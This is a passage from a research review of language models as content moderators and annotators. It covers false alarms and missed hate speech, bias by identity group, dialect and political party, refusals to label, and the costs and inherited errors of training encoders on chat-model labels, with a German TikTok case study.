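Earlier chat models also flagged harmless comments, and offensive words explain only some of these errors. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on harmless comments from Civil Comments and two other corpora. About half of the comments it wrongly flagged contained no offensive term. All eleven models compared on Civil Comments flagged harmless comments more often when they contained offensive terms.

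Wang and colleagues suspected that models imagine an argument when a comment lacks context. They took short comments without offensive terms that a model had wrongly flagged, and asked the same model to imagine who wrote each one and in what situation. They then did the same for comments the model had correctly cleared. The scenarios for the wrongly flagged comments leaned more toward debate, conspiracy and politics. The researchers don't treat these scenarios as true accounts of how the model decided. But placing topic cues before comments changed the false-alarm rate, so topic can affect the label.

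GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly flagged the comment "Yes you are." Two other published false alarms, "Can you read?" and "I hope you have no children in school", also contain "you". Three examples are weak evidence, and Wang and colleagues studied topics rather than pronouns, but the examples fit the later finding. But if missing context were the main problem, showing Haiku the previous comment should have reduced its flags, and it increased them.

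In this study, larger models usually raised fewer false alarms than smaller models in the same family. The newer Claude models were an exception, since Sonnet 5.5 flagged more harmless news comments than the smaller Haiku 5.5.

### Do all chat models over-flag?

GPT-5-mini flagged too much speech as hateful in two separate tests. In September 2026, *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) used it to relabel HateBench, a set of about 7,800 texts that language models wrote and people labeled as hateful or not. GPT-5-mini called 748 of the non-hateful texts hateful (about 18%) and 270 of the hateful texts non-hateful. It found 91.8% of the hate speech, with a precision of 81.7%.

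Becker and colleagues also checked 900 newly generated texts by hand and found the same imbalance, with 58 texts wrongly labeled "hate" and 19 wrongly labeled "non-hate". Some of the generated texts contain profanity without hate, especially those written in response to prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. Such texts could easily mislead a detector and may be less common among ordinary comments.

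The other test used posts by real people. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave eight chat models 766 Reddit posts from communities that discuss AI. Three researchers had labeled the posts, 112 of them (14.6%) as toxic. All eight models received the same definition of toxicity and the same rules for borderline cases, including one that criticism of an AI company is not toxic unless it becomes rude or insulting. The flag rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

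| Model | Share flagged (raters: 14.6%) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 29% | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 17% | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 16% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Kimi-K2 | 14% | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| GLM-4-32B | 8% | 0.73 | 0.38 |

Given the same instructions, GPT-5-mini flagged almost four times as many posts as GLM-4-32B. It missed only two of the 112 toxic posts, but about half of its flags were wrong. GLM-4-32B missed 69. The newer GPT-5.4-mini was close to balanced and agreed best with the raters, with a kappa of 0.72. These differences are much larger than those between Haiku's prompts on news comments, which suggests that the choice of model can affect the flag rate more than the prompt's wording does.

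The rules for borderline cases may have helped GPT-5.4-mini, since the researchers who labeled the posts also wrote those rules. The news raters had only a short definition. Nobody has tested GPT-5.4-mini on the news comments or checked whether it flags comments containing "you" too often. Yue and Vance tested only two commercial models, both from Anthropic.

### When chat models flag too little

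The same model can flag too much or too little depending on whether it is asked about toxicity or hate speech. On the Reddit conversations with hate speech labels, Haiku flagged 47.6% of comments as toxic but only 14.8% as hate speech, while the raters labeled 23.6% as hate speech. Asking about hate speech cut Haiku's flag rate on harmless comments from 33.1% to 5.8%, but these figures imply that it found only about 44% of the hate speech. On Gab, its overall rate was much closer to the raters', with 41.0% of posts flagged as hate speech compared with their 43.3%. Much of the apparent over-flagging on hate speech corpora therefore comes from asking about toxicity when the gold labels mark hate speech, because an ordinary insult is toxic without being hateful.

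In both corpora, the raters read whole conversations, but Haiku received each comment alone, so it may have missed hate speech whose meaning depended on an earlier comment.

*MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026) found more severe under-flagging in Bengali social media comments. People called 46 of 500 comments hateful, while Claude called 26 hateful, Gemini 11, Grok 10 and ChatGPT 9. On average, the models caught only about nine of the 46 comments that people called hateful.

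The prompt told the models to answer "No" when they were unsure whether a comment was hateful. Pramanik and colleagues blame this instruction for the models finding too little hate speech, noting that the models also overused the default answers for a comment's topic and sentiment. That is plausible, but the human raters had the same instructions and still found far more hate speech. The models may have been unsure more often because they are worse at Bengali than the raters. Telling these explanations apart would require repeating the test without the default answer, or with the same prompt in English.

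*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) found few errors of either kind in a language model's labels for conversations between software developers. The sample excluded every conversation that a separate validator had marked as a likely error. People reviewed 200 conversations labeled toxic and disagreed with seven of those labels. They also reviewed 4,800 labeled non-toxic and found four toxic ones. The result shows that screening can leave a fairly clean set of labels, but it doesn't show how accurate the model was before screening.

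### Do encoders make the same mistake?

Encoders can also over-flag. The IMSYPP hate speech classifier flagged 37.3% of the news comments at its usual setting, more than either Claude model. The CardiffNLP classifier flagged 15.5% and did better than Haiku on both kinds of error, finding 77% of the toxic comments and flagging 10% of the harmless ones.

Like the chat models, Detoxify is sensitive to "you", but the effect on news comments is much smaller in percentage points. At the raters' flag rate, it flagged harmless comments with four or more second-person words 3.2 times as often as those with none, about the same ratio as Qwen's. It rarely flagged the comments with none, so the difference is only 5.8 percentage points, compared with 38.8 for Haiku's option letters. Some of that gap comes from Haiku's much higher flag rate.

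The rewriting experiment gave a similar result. Changing "they" to "you" in harmless replies to other replies raised Detoxify's flag rate from 1.1% to 2.4% and Haiku's from 9.8% to 14.6%. For the other six encoders, set at the raters' flag rate, the change was half a percentage point or less.

Detoxify's advantage doesn't hold on every site. On Gab, it flagged non-hateful posts containing "you" 15.6 points more often than those without it, while Haiku's gap was 5.9 points when asked about hate speech. Detoxify scores toxicity, and a researcher can't ask it a different question. On the Wikipedia conversations, Detoxify's gap was only 0.6 points, though its training data may overlap with that corpus.

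## Do the errors fall unevenly on groups, dialects and political sides?

Older classifiers often flagged harmless text because it mentioned gay or Black people. The chat models of 2025 and 2026 seem to do this much less, but some miss hatred aimed at women that they would flag if it were aimed at another group. The evidence on dialect is weaker, and most of it concerns older models.

Each kind of bias needs its own test, because a model can do well on one test and badly on another. Researchers test whether mentioning a group changes a label by swapping only the group's name in a sentence. They test whether a model agrees more with some raters than others by comparing how often it agrees with men and women, or with white and non-white raters. They test whether the author's identity or party matters by adding that information to the prompt and checking whether the label changes.

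### Group names as a false signal

A classifier trained on comments in which "gay" appears mostly in insults may learn that the word itself is a sign of abuse. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) credits Dixon and colleagues with demonstrating and measuring this problem in 2018 with artificial sentences.

Perspective still had this problem years later. Becker and colleagues found that, on the HateBench texts about gay people, it correctly flagged 87 hateful texts and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, so 15% of its flags were right. One of the harmless texts it flagged began "Gay people are awesome". Nearly all the other detectors they tested also did badly on this group. The texts were machine-written, and ordinary comments may contain fewer such cheerful statements about identity.

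Other commercial services made similar errors. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Perspective, with about five million queries. One experiment replaced the name of a marginalized group with that of a dominant group and compared the scores. The researchers concluded that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. In another experiment, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people. Half of the sentences were harmless, so the service flagged at least 185 harmless ones.

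Chat models did better than the older tools on the same sentences. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, inserted the names of 125 groups into fixed sentence patterns, some hateful, some neutral and some positive. On positive sentences without slurs, Perspective and Mistral's moderation service averaged about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other five systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged below 0.02. An average of 0.1 is well below the usual threshold for a flag, but the scores for some groups were much higher. Perspective averaged 0.60 on positive sentences about "stupid people", and Mistral's service gave more than 0.99 to positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan.

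### The same sentence about seven groups

The most careful test of recent chat models, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, November 2026), used 421 sentence patterns from HateCheck, a set of written test cases. Each pattern appears in seven versions, one each about women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The correct label is the same for all seven.

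The models were DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, all from Chinese developers. Each had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless text) of at least 95%. But changing only the group changed Hy4's label in 10.5% of the 325 hateful patterns, DeepSeek's in 6.2% and MiniMax's in less than 1%.

Most of the gap came from sentences about women. Hy4 missed about 9% of the hateful sentences about women, but an average of about 1% when the same sentences were about the other groups, a difference of 8.3 percentage points. The difference was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM. If a website had equal numbers of hateful posts about women and about another group, Hy4 would, at these error rates, detect about 8% fewer of the posts about women.

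The models' explanations suggest how the labels came to differ. Hy4 called "I really can't stand women like you" a "personal dislike toward a specific individual", but called the version about trans people hate speech. Wang and Song found this contrast in 22 of the 30 patterns in which Hy4 missed the version about women. The stated reasons contradict each other, though they may not be what produced the labels.

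Some of these misses are defensible. DeepSeek and GLM did not flag a threat to murder "that woman", though they flagged the same threat against "that trans person". "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a stranger, while "that trans person" suggests that the person's group matters to the writer, so the two threats differ in more than their target. The same defence doesn't apply to Hy4's failure to flag "Women are just so sickening", which is about women as a group.

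Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt barely helped, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's gap for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, and both changes could be due to chance. The definition doesn't include immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants grew from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Some of Hy4's explanations included a statement that immigrants weren't on the list.

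The models showed much less bias on harmless sentences. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of those about Black people, compared with 3.6% or less for every other group, but eight of the 13 errors behind that higher rate were on reclaimed slurs (those that members of a group use about themselves), which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On matched sentences the gap shrank to 3.6 points. With only 96 harmless patterns, the test could easily miss a small bias. Flagging reclaimed slurs also harms the people who use them, even if the group's name doesn't cause the error.

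### Why studies disagree about which group fares worst

Wang and Song's finding about women fits some other results and contradicts others. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models on hate speech about ten groups. Average AUC was lowest for women (0.57) and highest for LGBTQ+ people (0.69). In *Lost in Moderation*, however, the commercial services were generally most accurate on text about women.

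Neither of these studies used the same sentences for every group when it compared accuracy. If a dataset contained crude insults about one group and subtle stereotypes about another, a classifier would seem biased even if it ignored group names. The studies also tested different systems, so their results may not conflict. Wang and Song's matched sentences are better evidence that the group itself changes the label, but they are short and artificial, and the bias was large in only two of the four models.

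### How much do commercial models disagree?

Scores for Fasching and Lelkes's 958,500 hateful sentences also depend heavily on the choice of system. The table gives average scores for identical hateful sentences about two groups.

| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation service | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective | 0.51 | 0.59 |
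| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Comparing scores down a column can mislead because the systems use the scale differently. OpenAI's moderation service seems to flag anything above about 0.40, and Mistral's anything above about 0.63. Fasching and Lelkes report that the scores for 98 of the 125 groups had a standard deviation above 0.2 across the systems. But the systems' overall averages have a standard deviation of about 0.15, so much of that disagreement may come from some systems giving higher scores to everything.

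Comparing across a row avoids this problem. OpenAI's service scored the sentences about Christians almost twice as high as the same sentences about "woke people", while Mistral's scored the two sets nearly the same. Most definitions of hate speech protect religion but usually not political outlook, so OpenAI's gap may come from applying such a definition. The gap would still be a problem for a platform that wants to remove all hostile generalizations.

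The systems' scores differed most for slurs in friendly sentences. When sentences such as "All [slur] are great people" contained slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave average scores between 0.86 and 1.00, and OpenAI's moderation service gave average scores between 0.02 and 0.14. Both policies are reasonable. A slur can insult people even inside a compliment, but a system that always penalizes it will also flag people who have reclaimed the word.

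### African American English

In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely to be labeled offensive by models trained on widely used datasets, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. The same year, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a bias in the same direction in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

The bias came at least partly from the raters. Raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect it was probably written in. In a 2022 study, raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. An encoder trained on such labels would learn both tendencies.

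*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, the original version of Detoxify. Its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard American English, and its "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high. Some of the difference could come from content, unless the two sets of text said the same things. We also can't tell from these ratios how many harmless comments would cross a threshold.

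In *Who Speaks Matters*, Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024) tested how chat models' labels change with the speaker's identity, while trying to keep the content fixed. They took 3,000 sentences, 600 of them hateful, and added the identity in two ways. In one version, they put a phrase such as "The British person said" before the sentence. In the other, Llama 3 8B rewrote the sentence in a dialect. The table shows the percentage of labels that changed for two of the five identities.

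| Model | Named as African American | Named as British | Rewritten, African American | Rewritten, British |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.0 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.7 | 3.2 | 10.1 | 12.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.3 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.3 | 1.8 | 8.5 | 10.5 |

Naming the speaker had little effect on the two stronger models. Rewriting sentences in a dialect changed more of their labels, and British dialect changed slightly more than African American English. These totals include changes both to and from "hateful". Among sentences that a model first labelled harmless, those rewritten in African American or Jamaican dialect were more likely than the others to become "hateful", which matches the older bias.

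The rewriting makes these results hard to trust. In one published example, the British version changed a wish to "shoot" some children into a suggestion that a "bashing" would sort them out. The label changed to "not hateful", perhaps because the threat was milder. Llama also returned a refusal instead of a rewrite 372 times. If Malik and colleagues left the refusals in the test, a model would probably have labeled them harmless, and they could account for up to about a quarter of GPT-4 Turbo's changed labels. A better test would use real posts by speakers of the dialect, labeled by raters who also speak it, and include the chat models of 2026.

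### Whose labels do the models match?

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, compared labels from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash with labels from individual raters whose gender, race and education were known. They used three prompts per dataset and adjusted for how much the raters disagreed about each text. The table shows which raters the models tended to agree with more.

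| What the raters judged | Race | Gender | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media posts | non-white | women and non-binary people | no college |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | white | women and non-binary people (GPT-4o mini only) | no college |
| Politeness of emails | white | women and non-binary people | college |
| Toxicity of Wikipedia comments | not recorded | men | no clear difference |

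The three models mostly favored the same group within each dataset, but that group changed from one dataset to another. This suggests that the differences come more from the raters or the task than from a fixed preference in the models. Some of the differences for emails were small enough to be due to chance.

The differences between groups were all small. Brown and colleagues express them as probabilities between 0.46 and 0.55, where 0.50 apparently means no difference. If so, a model that agreed with 75% of one group's labels would agree with at most about 79% of the other's. Disagreement among the raters mattered far more, partly because no label can match both sides of a split vote.

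Brown and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern. They combined all non-white raters into one group, which could hide a difference between, say, Black and Asian raters. Averaging over all texts could also hide a large disagreement on the few that concern a rater's own group. And small demographic gaps are compatible with the 2022 finding by Sap and colleagues that raters' beliefs affect their labels, because gender, race and education capture those beliefs only roughly.

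### Party names and personas

GPT-5.2's excess flags on German comments about border control might affect one political side more than the other, but they don't show whether a model's labels depend on the side itself. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, tested this on a task other than labelling abuse. They asked four models whether each of 200 statements about immigration from Austrian party manifestos was positive, negative or neutral. Each statement appeared once without a party name and once with each of four party names, as in "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy."

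The models were 13.9 percentage points more likely to call a statement positive when the Greens' name was attached, and 17.2 points more likely to call it negative when the name was that of the far-right Freedom Party. The names of the center-left and center-right parties had smaller effects in the same directions. In the original experiment, ten human coders had reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party.

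Vallejo Vera and Driggers also conclude that party names influence models more than they influence people. In comparable regressions, the Greens' name raised the chance of a positive label by 22 points for people and 46 for the models. In their more conservative regression, the models' figure was 13.9 points, so the size of the gap is quite uncertain.

Using the party name can be reasonable, because "objective immigration policy" probably does mean something different in a Freedom Party manifesto than in another party's. But a researcher who wants to compare how parties write about immigration can't use labels that depend on the party's name. The same problem would arise with abuse labels if the prompt included a username or profile that revealed the writer's politics. The simplest precaution is to leave that information out.

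A persona prompt assigns an identity to the model instead of to the post's writer. In *Hate Personified*, Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024) told GPT-3.5 that it was a certain kind of person and asked whether posts were hateful. It flagged 47% of posts when told it was a conservative and 53% when told it was a liberal. The figures were 46% for a man and 58% for a non-binary person, and 56% for a white person and 64% for a Black person. They scored every persona against the majority label, so the test can't show whether the "conservative" labels resemble those of real conservatives.

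Political personas also had modest effects on hate speech detection by newer models. When Debevc and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B different personas, its score on a political questionnaire ranged from −7.4 as a Marxist to +6.9 as a supporter of free markets, on a scale from −10 to +10. But the assigned ideology typically changed the average predicted probability of hate by only 0.02 to 0.14, about as much as rewording the instructions did. This is broadly consistent with the six-point gap between GPT-3.5's liberal and conservative personas.

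Other cues in the prompt can affect labels more. When Masud and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that a man had called a post hateful, it flagged 70% of posts, compared with 44% when the man had supposedly called it non-hateful. Invented vote shares also changed the labels, so including the number of user reports in a moderation prompt would let organized groups influence the result. Naming the country where a post was written improved agreement between FlanT5-XXL, an older open model, and raters in all five countries tested. GPT-3.5 still agreed more with raters in the United States, Britain and Australia than with those in South Africa and Singapore.

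### When a model won't give a label

Refusals can also fall unevenly, because slurs and group names tend to trigger them. Fasching and Lelkes report that Mistral Large often refused to score sentences containing slurs. Its average scores for the groups those slurs target therefore leave out many of the sentences a platform would most want to catch.

Researchers have handled missing labels in different ways. Kumarage, Bhattacharjee and Garland (2024), in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate*, counted a refusal as a "hate" label when they tested GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Falcon on HateCheck. This raises a model's score on hateful text, even if the model reacted only to a slur, and adds false alarms on harmless text that quotes or reclaims a slur. Masud and colleagues discarded all replies without a clear label, not only refusals, and reduced the model's score in proportion.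 Llama 3 8B gave 679 such replies on about 1,580 English posts, while GPT-3.5 gave two on 500. GPT-3.5 gave 222 on 500 Arabic posts when the prompt was also in Arabic.

*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often models refused a related task, rewriting hateful text to remove the hate. Mixtral refused 3.7% of the time on one dataset and 32.5% on HateXplain, whose posts name social groups much more often. The paper suggests that the group names caused the extra refusals, but the datasets differ in other ways, and models may refuse less often when asked to label a hateful post than when asked to rewrite it.

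Refusals seem to be much rarer with some recent models. Claude Haiku 5.5 almost always gave a usable label for news comments, though these contain fewer slurs than hate speech datasets do. Researchers should still report missing labels separately for each group, since a low overall rate could hide a high rate for posts containing a particular slur.

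## Can a chat model's labels replace human labels for training a classifier?

A chat model's labels can often replace human labels if the alternative is one crowdworker's label per comment. In April 2026, Hakimi and colleagues trained encoders on GPT-5.2's labels for German TikTok comments, and most did as well as encoders trained on raters' labels, or slightly better. Labels from trained research assistants seem harder to replace.

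In this combined design, researchers use a chat model only once, to label a few thousand or a few tens of thousands of comments. They then train a small encoder on those labels, and the encoder labels all later comments. People still label a smaller set to test the result. *From Detection to Characterization* (2026) used this design to study ragebait (posts meant to provoke anger) on Japanese X. A language model labeled the training posts, people independently checked a sample, and encoders searched the full collection.

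### Cost and speed

The main reason to train an encoder is that running a chat model on every comment is expensive. The table gives approximate costs for a million comments. The DistilBERT and GPT-4 figures are estimates for game chat from *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen, 2025). The others are scaled up from the TikTok study's bills and computing times.

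| Annotator | Task | Cost per million comments |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | toxic or clean | $5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, rented graphics cards | is it about immigration? | $22 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, reasoning off, rented cards | two questions with reasons | $270 |
| GPT-5.2, overnight batch service | two questions with reasons | $1,080 |
| GPT-4, commercial service | toxic or clean | $1,400 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, reasoning on, rented cards | two questions with reasons | $2,800 |
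| Crowdworkers, one per comment | two questions | $51,000 to $83,000 |

The GPT-4 cost figure is rough. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen give the same cost for GPT-3.5, although OpenAI charged far less for it, and a slightly lower cost for prompts with examples, which are longer. But the actual bill for GPT-5.2 was of the same order of magnitude.

At these prices, a site with a million comments a day would spend about $394,000 a year on GPT-5.2, or about $1,800 a year on DistilBERT plus the one-time cost of its training labels.

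DistilBERT took 0.1 seconds per message on an ordinary processor, and GPT-4 took 1.1 seconds. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen put the limit for live game chat at about 0.1 seconds, so of the two, only DistilBERT is fast enough to block a message before other players read it. Delay matters less when labeling an archive. Llama labeled 140 TikTok comments a second on four data-center graphics cards, while crowdworkers were paid for about ten seconds per comment.

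Encoders have a similar advantage on other tasks. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on film reviews, news topics and encyclopedia entries. The encoders were ten to a hundred times cheaper and faster, and their macro-F1 was competitive or better.

A chat model is more attractive when the rules keep changing. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents an open model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether a text breaks it. OpenAI recommends it for new kinds of harm, for policies that need to adapt quickly and for developers with too few examples to train a classifier. But its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it.

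Training a classifier on a chat model's labels makes policy changes less of an obstacle. Hakimi and colleagues paid $28 for GPT-5.2 to label their whole pool, and training one encoder on those labels took about half an hour on one graphics card. A platform could repeat both steps whenever its policy changed, though it would also need new human labels to test the result.

### The TikTok experiment

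The comments came from the official TikTok accounts of six German parties between January 2024 and September 2025. After removing duplicates, emoji-only comments and comments in other languages, the researchers had 277,902 left. Llama 3.3 70B picked out the 25,974 that discussed immigration. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-122B then each labeled all of these with the two-question prompt.

Six crowdworkers labeled 5,000 of the comments. Several raters labeled each of 1,200 comments, which became the gold set, and a single rater labeled each of the other 3,800, which became the human training set. The researchers trained four encoders on each set of labels, ten times each, with a different random seed each time. They used 15% of the gold comments to decide when to stop training and the rest to test the encoders.

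The table gives the average macro-F1 over the ten runs.

| Training labels | Cost | german-bert | ModernGBERT | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from raters | $316 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4 | 0.736 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.718 | 0.771 | 0.759 | 0.752 |
| 3,800 from Qwen3.5 | $11 | 0.708 | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.692 |
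| 24,774 from Qwen3.5 | $73 | 0.739 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.730 |

Three encoders scored practically the same whether trained on 3,800 labels from GPT-5.2 or 3,800 from the human raters, while ModernGBERT scored clearly higher with the GPT-5.2 labels. With all 24,774 labels, GPT-5.2 led by 0.024 to 0.045 on three encoders, but human labels stayed ahead on german-bert, 0.740 to 0.718.

That exception may come from a single failed training run, though this is only a guess. Over all 40 runs with GPT-5.2's full set of labels, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.053, compared with 0.018 for Qwen3.5's. An encoder that learned to flag nothing would score about 0.44, and one such run among german-bert's ten would produce almost exactly the larger spread. Without that run, german-bert would average about 0.75, slightly above its score with human labels.

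Every encoder performed worse when trained on Qwen3.5's labels than on the same number of labels from human raters. With all 24,774 Qwen3.5 labels, the encoders performed about as well as they did with the raters' labels, so the larger number of labels made up for their lower quality.

Hakimi and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2's advantage depends on the two-question prompt. Their scores support this only for the smaller training set. With 3,800 labels from the one-question prompt, every encoder scored lower than with human labels. With 24,774 such labels, the encoders scored between 0.739 and 0.751. Three of them scored higher than with human labels, and german-bert scored 0.001 lower.

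The study also tested active learning, in which the classifier chooses the comments that someone should label next, usually those it is least sure about. ModernGBERT reached 0.703 with 530 human labels chosen this way, which cost $44, compared with 0.677 with 530 chosen at random. But none of the four selection methods reliably beat random choice over the whole course of training, and labeling the entire pool with GPT-5.2 cost less and worked better.

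### Why did the human labels do no better?

The same six raters labeled the training comments and the gold set, so an encoder trained on their labels could score higher by learning their habits. GPT-5.2's labels worked as well for training despite lacking this advantage.

A likely reason the human labels didn't come out ahead is that each training comment had only one rater's label, which is noisy. In the main round, the strictest rater called 37% of comments anti-immigrant and the most lenient 16%. An encoder trained on these labels learns from a mixture of six raters' standards, while GPT-5.2 applied something closer to a single standard. GPT-5.2 was also about as good an annotator as another crowdworker. Three votes per training comment would have made the human labels more consistent and might have put them ahead, but the researchers didn't test this.

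The difference in cost between human and GPT-5.2 training labels is smaller than $316 against $28. The $316 comes from spreading the raters' $416 bill evenly over all 5,000 comments, but the 1,200 gold comments took more than half of the raters' judgments. Dividing the bill by judgments instead puts the 3,800 training labels at about $194 and the gold set at about $222. A team that trains on GPT-5.2's labels still needs the gold set, so the total would fall from $416 to about $250, a saving of 40%. The saving grows with the training set, because the gold set doesn't have to grow with it.

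Labeling with a chat model also spares people from reading thousands of hostile comments and lets researchers revise their guidelines without hiring annotators again.

### Mistakes the encoder inherits

An encoder can outperform the language model that labeled its training data. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Horych and colleagues, who had several language models vote on 48,330 labels for media bias. Classifiers trained on these labels beat the language models by 5–9% on a correlation measure and did about as well as classifiers trained on experts' labels. This can happen because random mistakes have no pattern for an encoder to learn.

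The TikTok encoders came close to GPT-5.2 but didn't clearly outperform it. GPT-5.2's agreement with the gold labels implies a macro-F1 of roughly 0.77 to 0.80, and ModernGBERT reached 0.771.

A chat model's systematic mistakes carry over to classifiers trained on its labels. Of 51 comments about border control, human raters labeled 33% anti-immigrant, GPT-5.2 labeled 82% and Qwen3.5 labeled 88%. Many such comments attack politicians or policies, such as the decision to open the border in 2015. Encoders trained on GPT-5.2's labels produced about five times as many false positives on this topic as its share of the test set would predict, compared with 2.4 times for encoders trained on human labels.

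Only about 11 test comments concerned border control, so removing them changed macro-F1 by at most 0.004. But by a rough calculation, the encoders trained on GPT-5.2's labels flagged six of the roughly seven harmless comments among them. A platform using such a classifier could therefore silence most criticism of border policy even if the classifier's overall score were good.

The encoders trained on chat models' labels were also more confident when they were wrong. The table shows how often wrong answers had a confidence above 90%, and the ratio of false alarms to misses.

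| Training labels | Errors made with over 90% confidence | False alarms per miss (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,800 from raters | 2–14% | 2.13 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | 11–30% | 2.15 |
| 24,774 from Qwen3.5 | 21–39% | 3.23 |

On platforms that send only uncertain cases to moderators, an encoder's errors are less likely to be reviewed the more confident they are. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen, for instance, propose a system in which a cheap classifier acts alone when its toxicity score is above 95% or below 5%. The remaining cases go to chat models and finally to people.

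Hakimi and colleagues attribute the extra confidence to the chat models' labels. But the encoders trained on those labels also had more than six times as many training comments, and a larger training set could make an encoder more confident regardless of who labeled it. Comparing the encoders' confidence when each is trained on 3,800 labels would separate the two causes.

### How far can the TikTok result be trusted?

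The gold set isn't independent of GPT-5.2, because the researchers used its one-question labels to choose which comments the raters saw. As a result, comments GPT-5.2 had missed were somewhat rarer in the test than in the full pool.

The raters confirmed only 61% of the "anti-immigrant" labels from the two-question prompt, so they weren't simply agreeing with the model, but by their standard about four in ten of those labels were wrong. Qwen3.5 had no part in choosing the comments, and its labels still roughly matched the raters' at full scale, so how they were chosen probably doesn't explain the main result.

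If Llama failed to recognize a coded remark about immigrants during the first filter, the remark never reached the raters or the encoders. The researchers had GPT-5.2 check 500 of the rejected comments, and it found none about immigration. But two language models could easily miss the same code words, so a human check would be more convincing.

The approach also did less well on another task in *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), where encoders trained on 1,497 human labels scored 2.9 to 3.3 points of F1 higher than encoders trained on the same number of model labels. Using all 11,451 model labels narrowed the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. Those labels cost less than $0.70, so a small team might accept the lower scores.

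### Whose labels improve a chat model?

Umansky, Kubli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving hate speech detection with large language models*, asked how good human labels must be to be worth using. They collected 494 German-language comments from two Swiss newspapers, including some that moderators had hidden or deleted. Five groups labeled every comment as hate speech, toxic speech or neither: three trained research assistants, 107 activists from a partner organization, 24 citizen scientists, 53 crowdworkers from Prolific and 17 from Appen. Three of the study's authors discussed and agreed on the gold labels.

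The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small chat model from 2024, on each group's majority labels for 100 or 250 comments. The table shows how well it separated harmful comments (hate or toxic) from harmless ones, measured by F1 scores calculated from the published counts.

| Labels used for tuning | F1, 100 comments | F1, 250 comments | False alarms, 250 (of 256) | Misses, 250 (of 238) |
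|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistants | 0.78 | 0.83 | 40 | 39 |
| Prolific crowdworkers | 0.76 | 0.77 | 38 | 65 |
| Citizen scientists | 0.77 | 0.77 | 63 | 51 |
| Activists | 0.71 | 0.68 | 18 | 105 |
| Appen crowdworkers | 0.74 | 0.68 | 60 | 85 |

Without any tuning, GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 0.79, with 106 false alarms and 12 misses. Tuning improved on that only with the research assistants' labels, and only with 250 comments. The assistants were also the only group whose labels, with an F1 of 0.84, were better than the untuned model's. Umansky and colleagues conclude that human labels help when the labelers are better at the task than the model.

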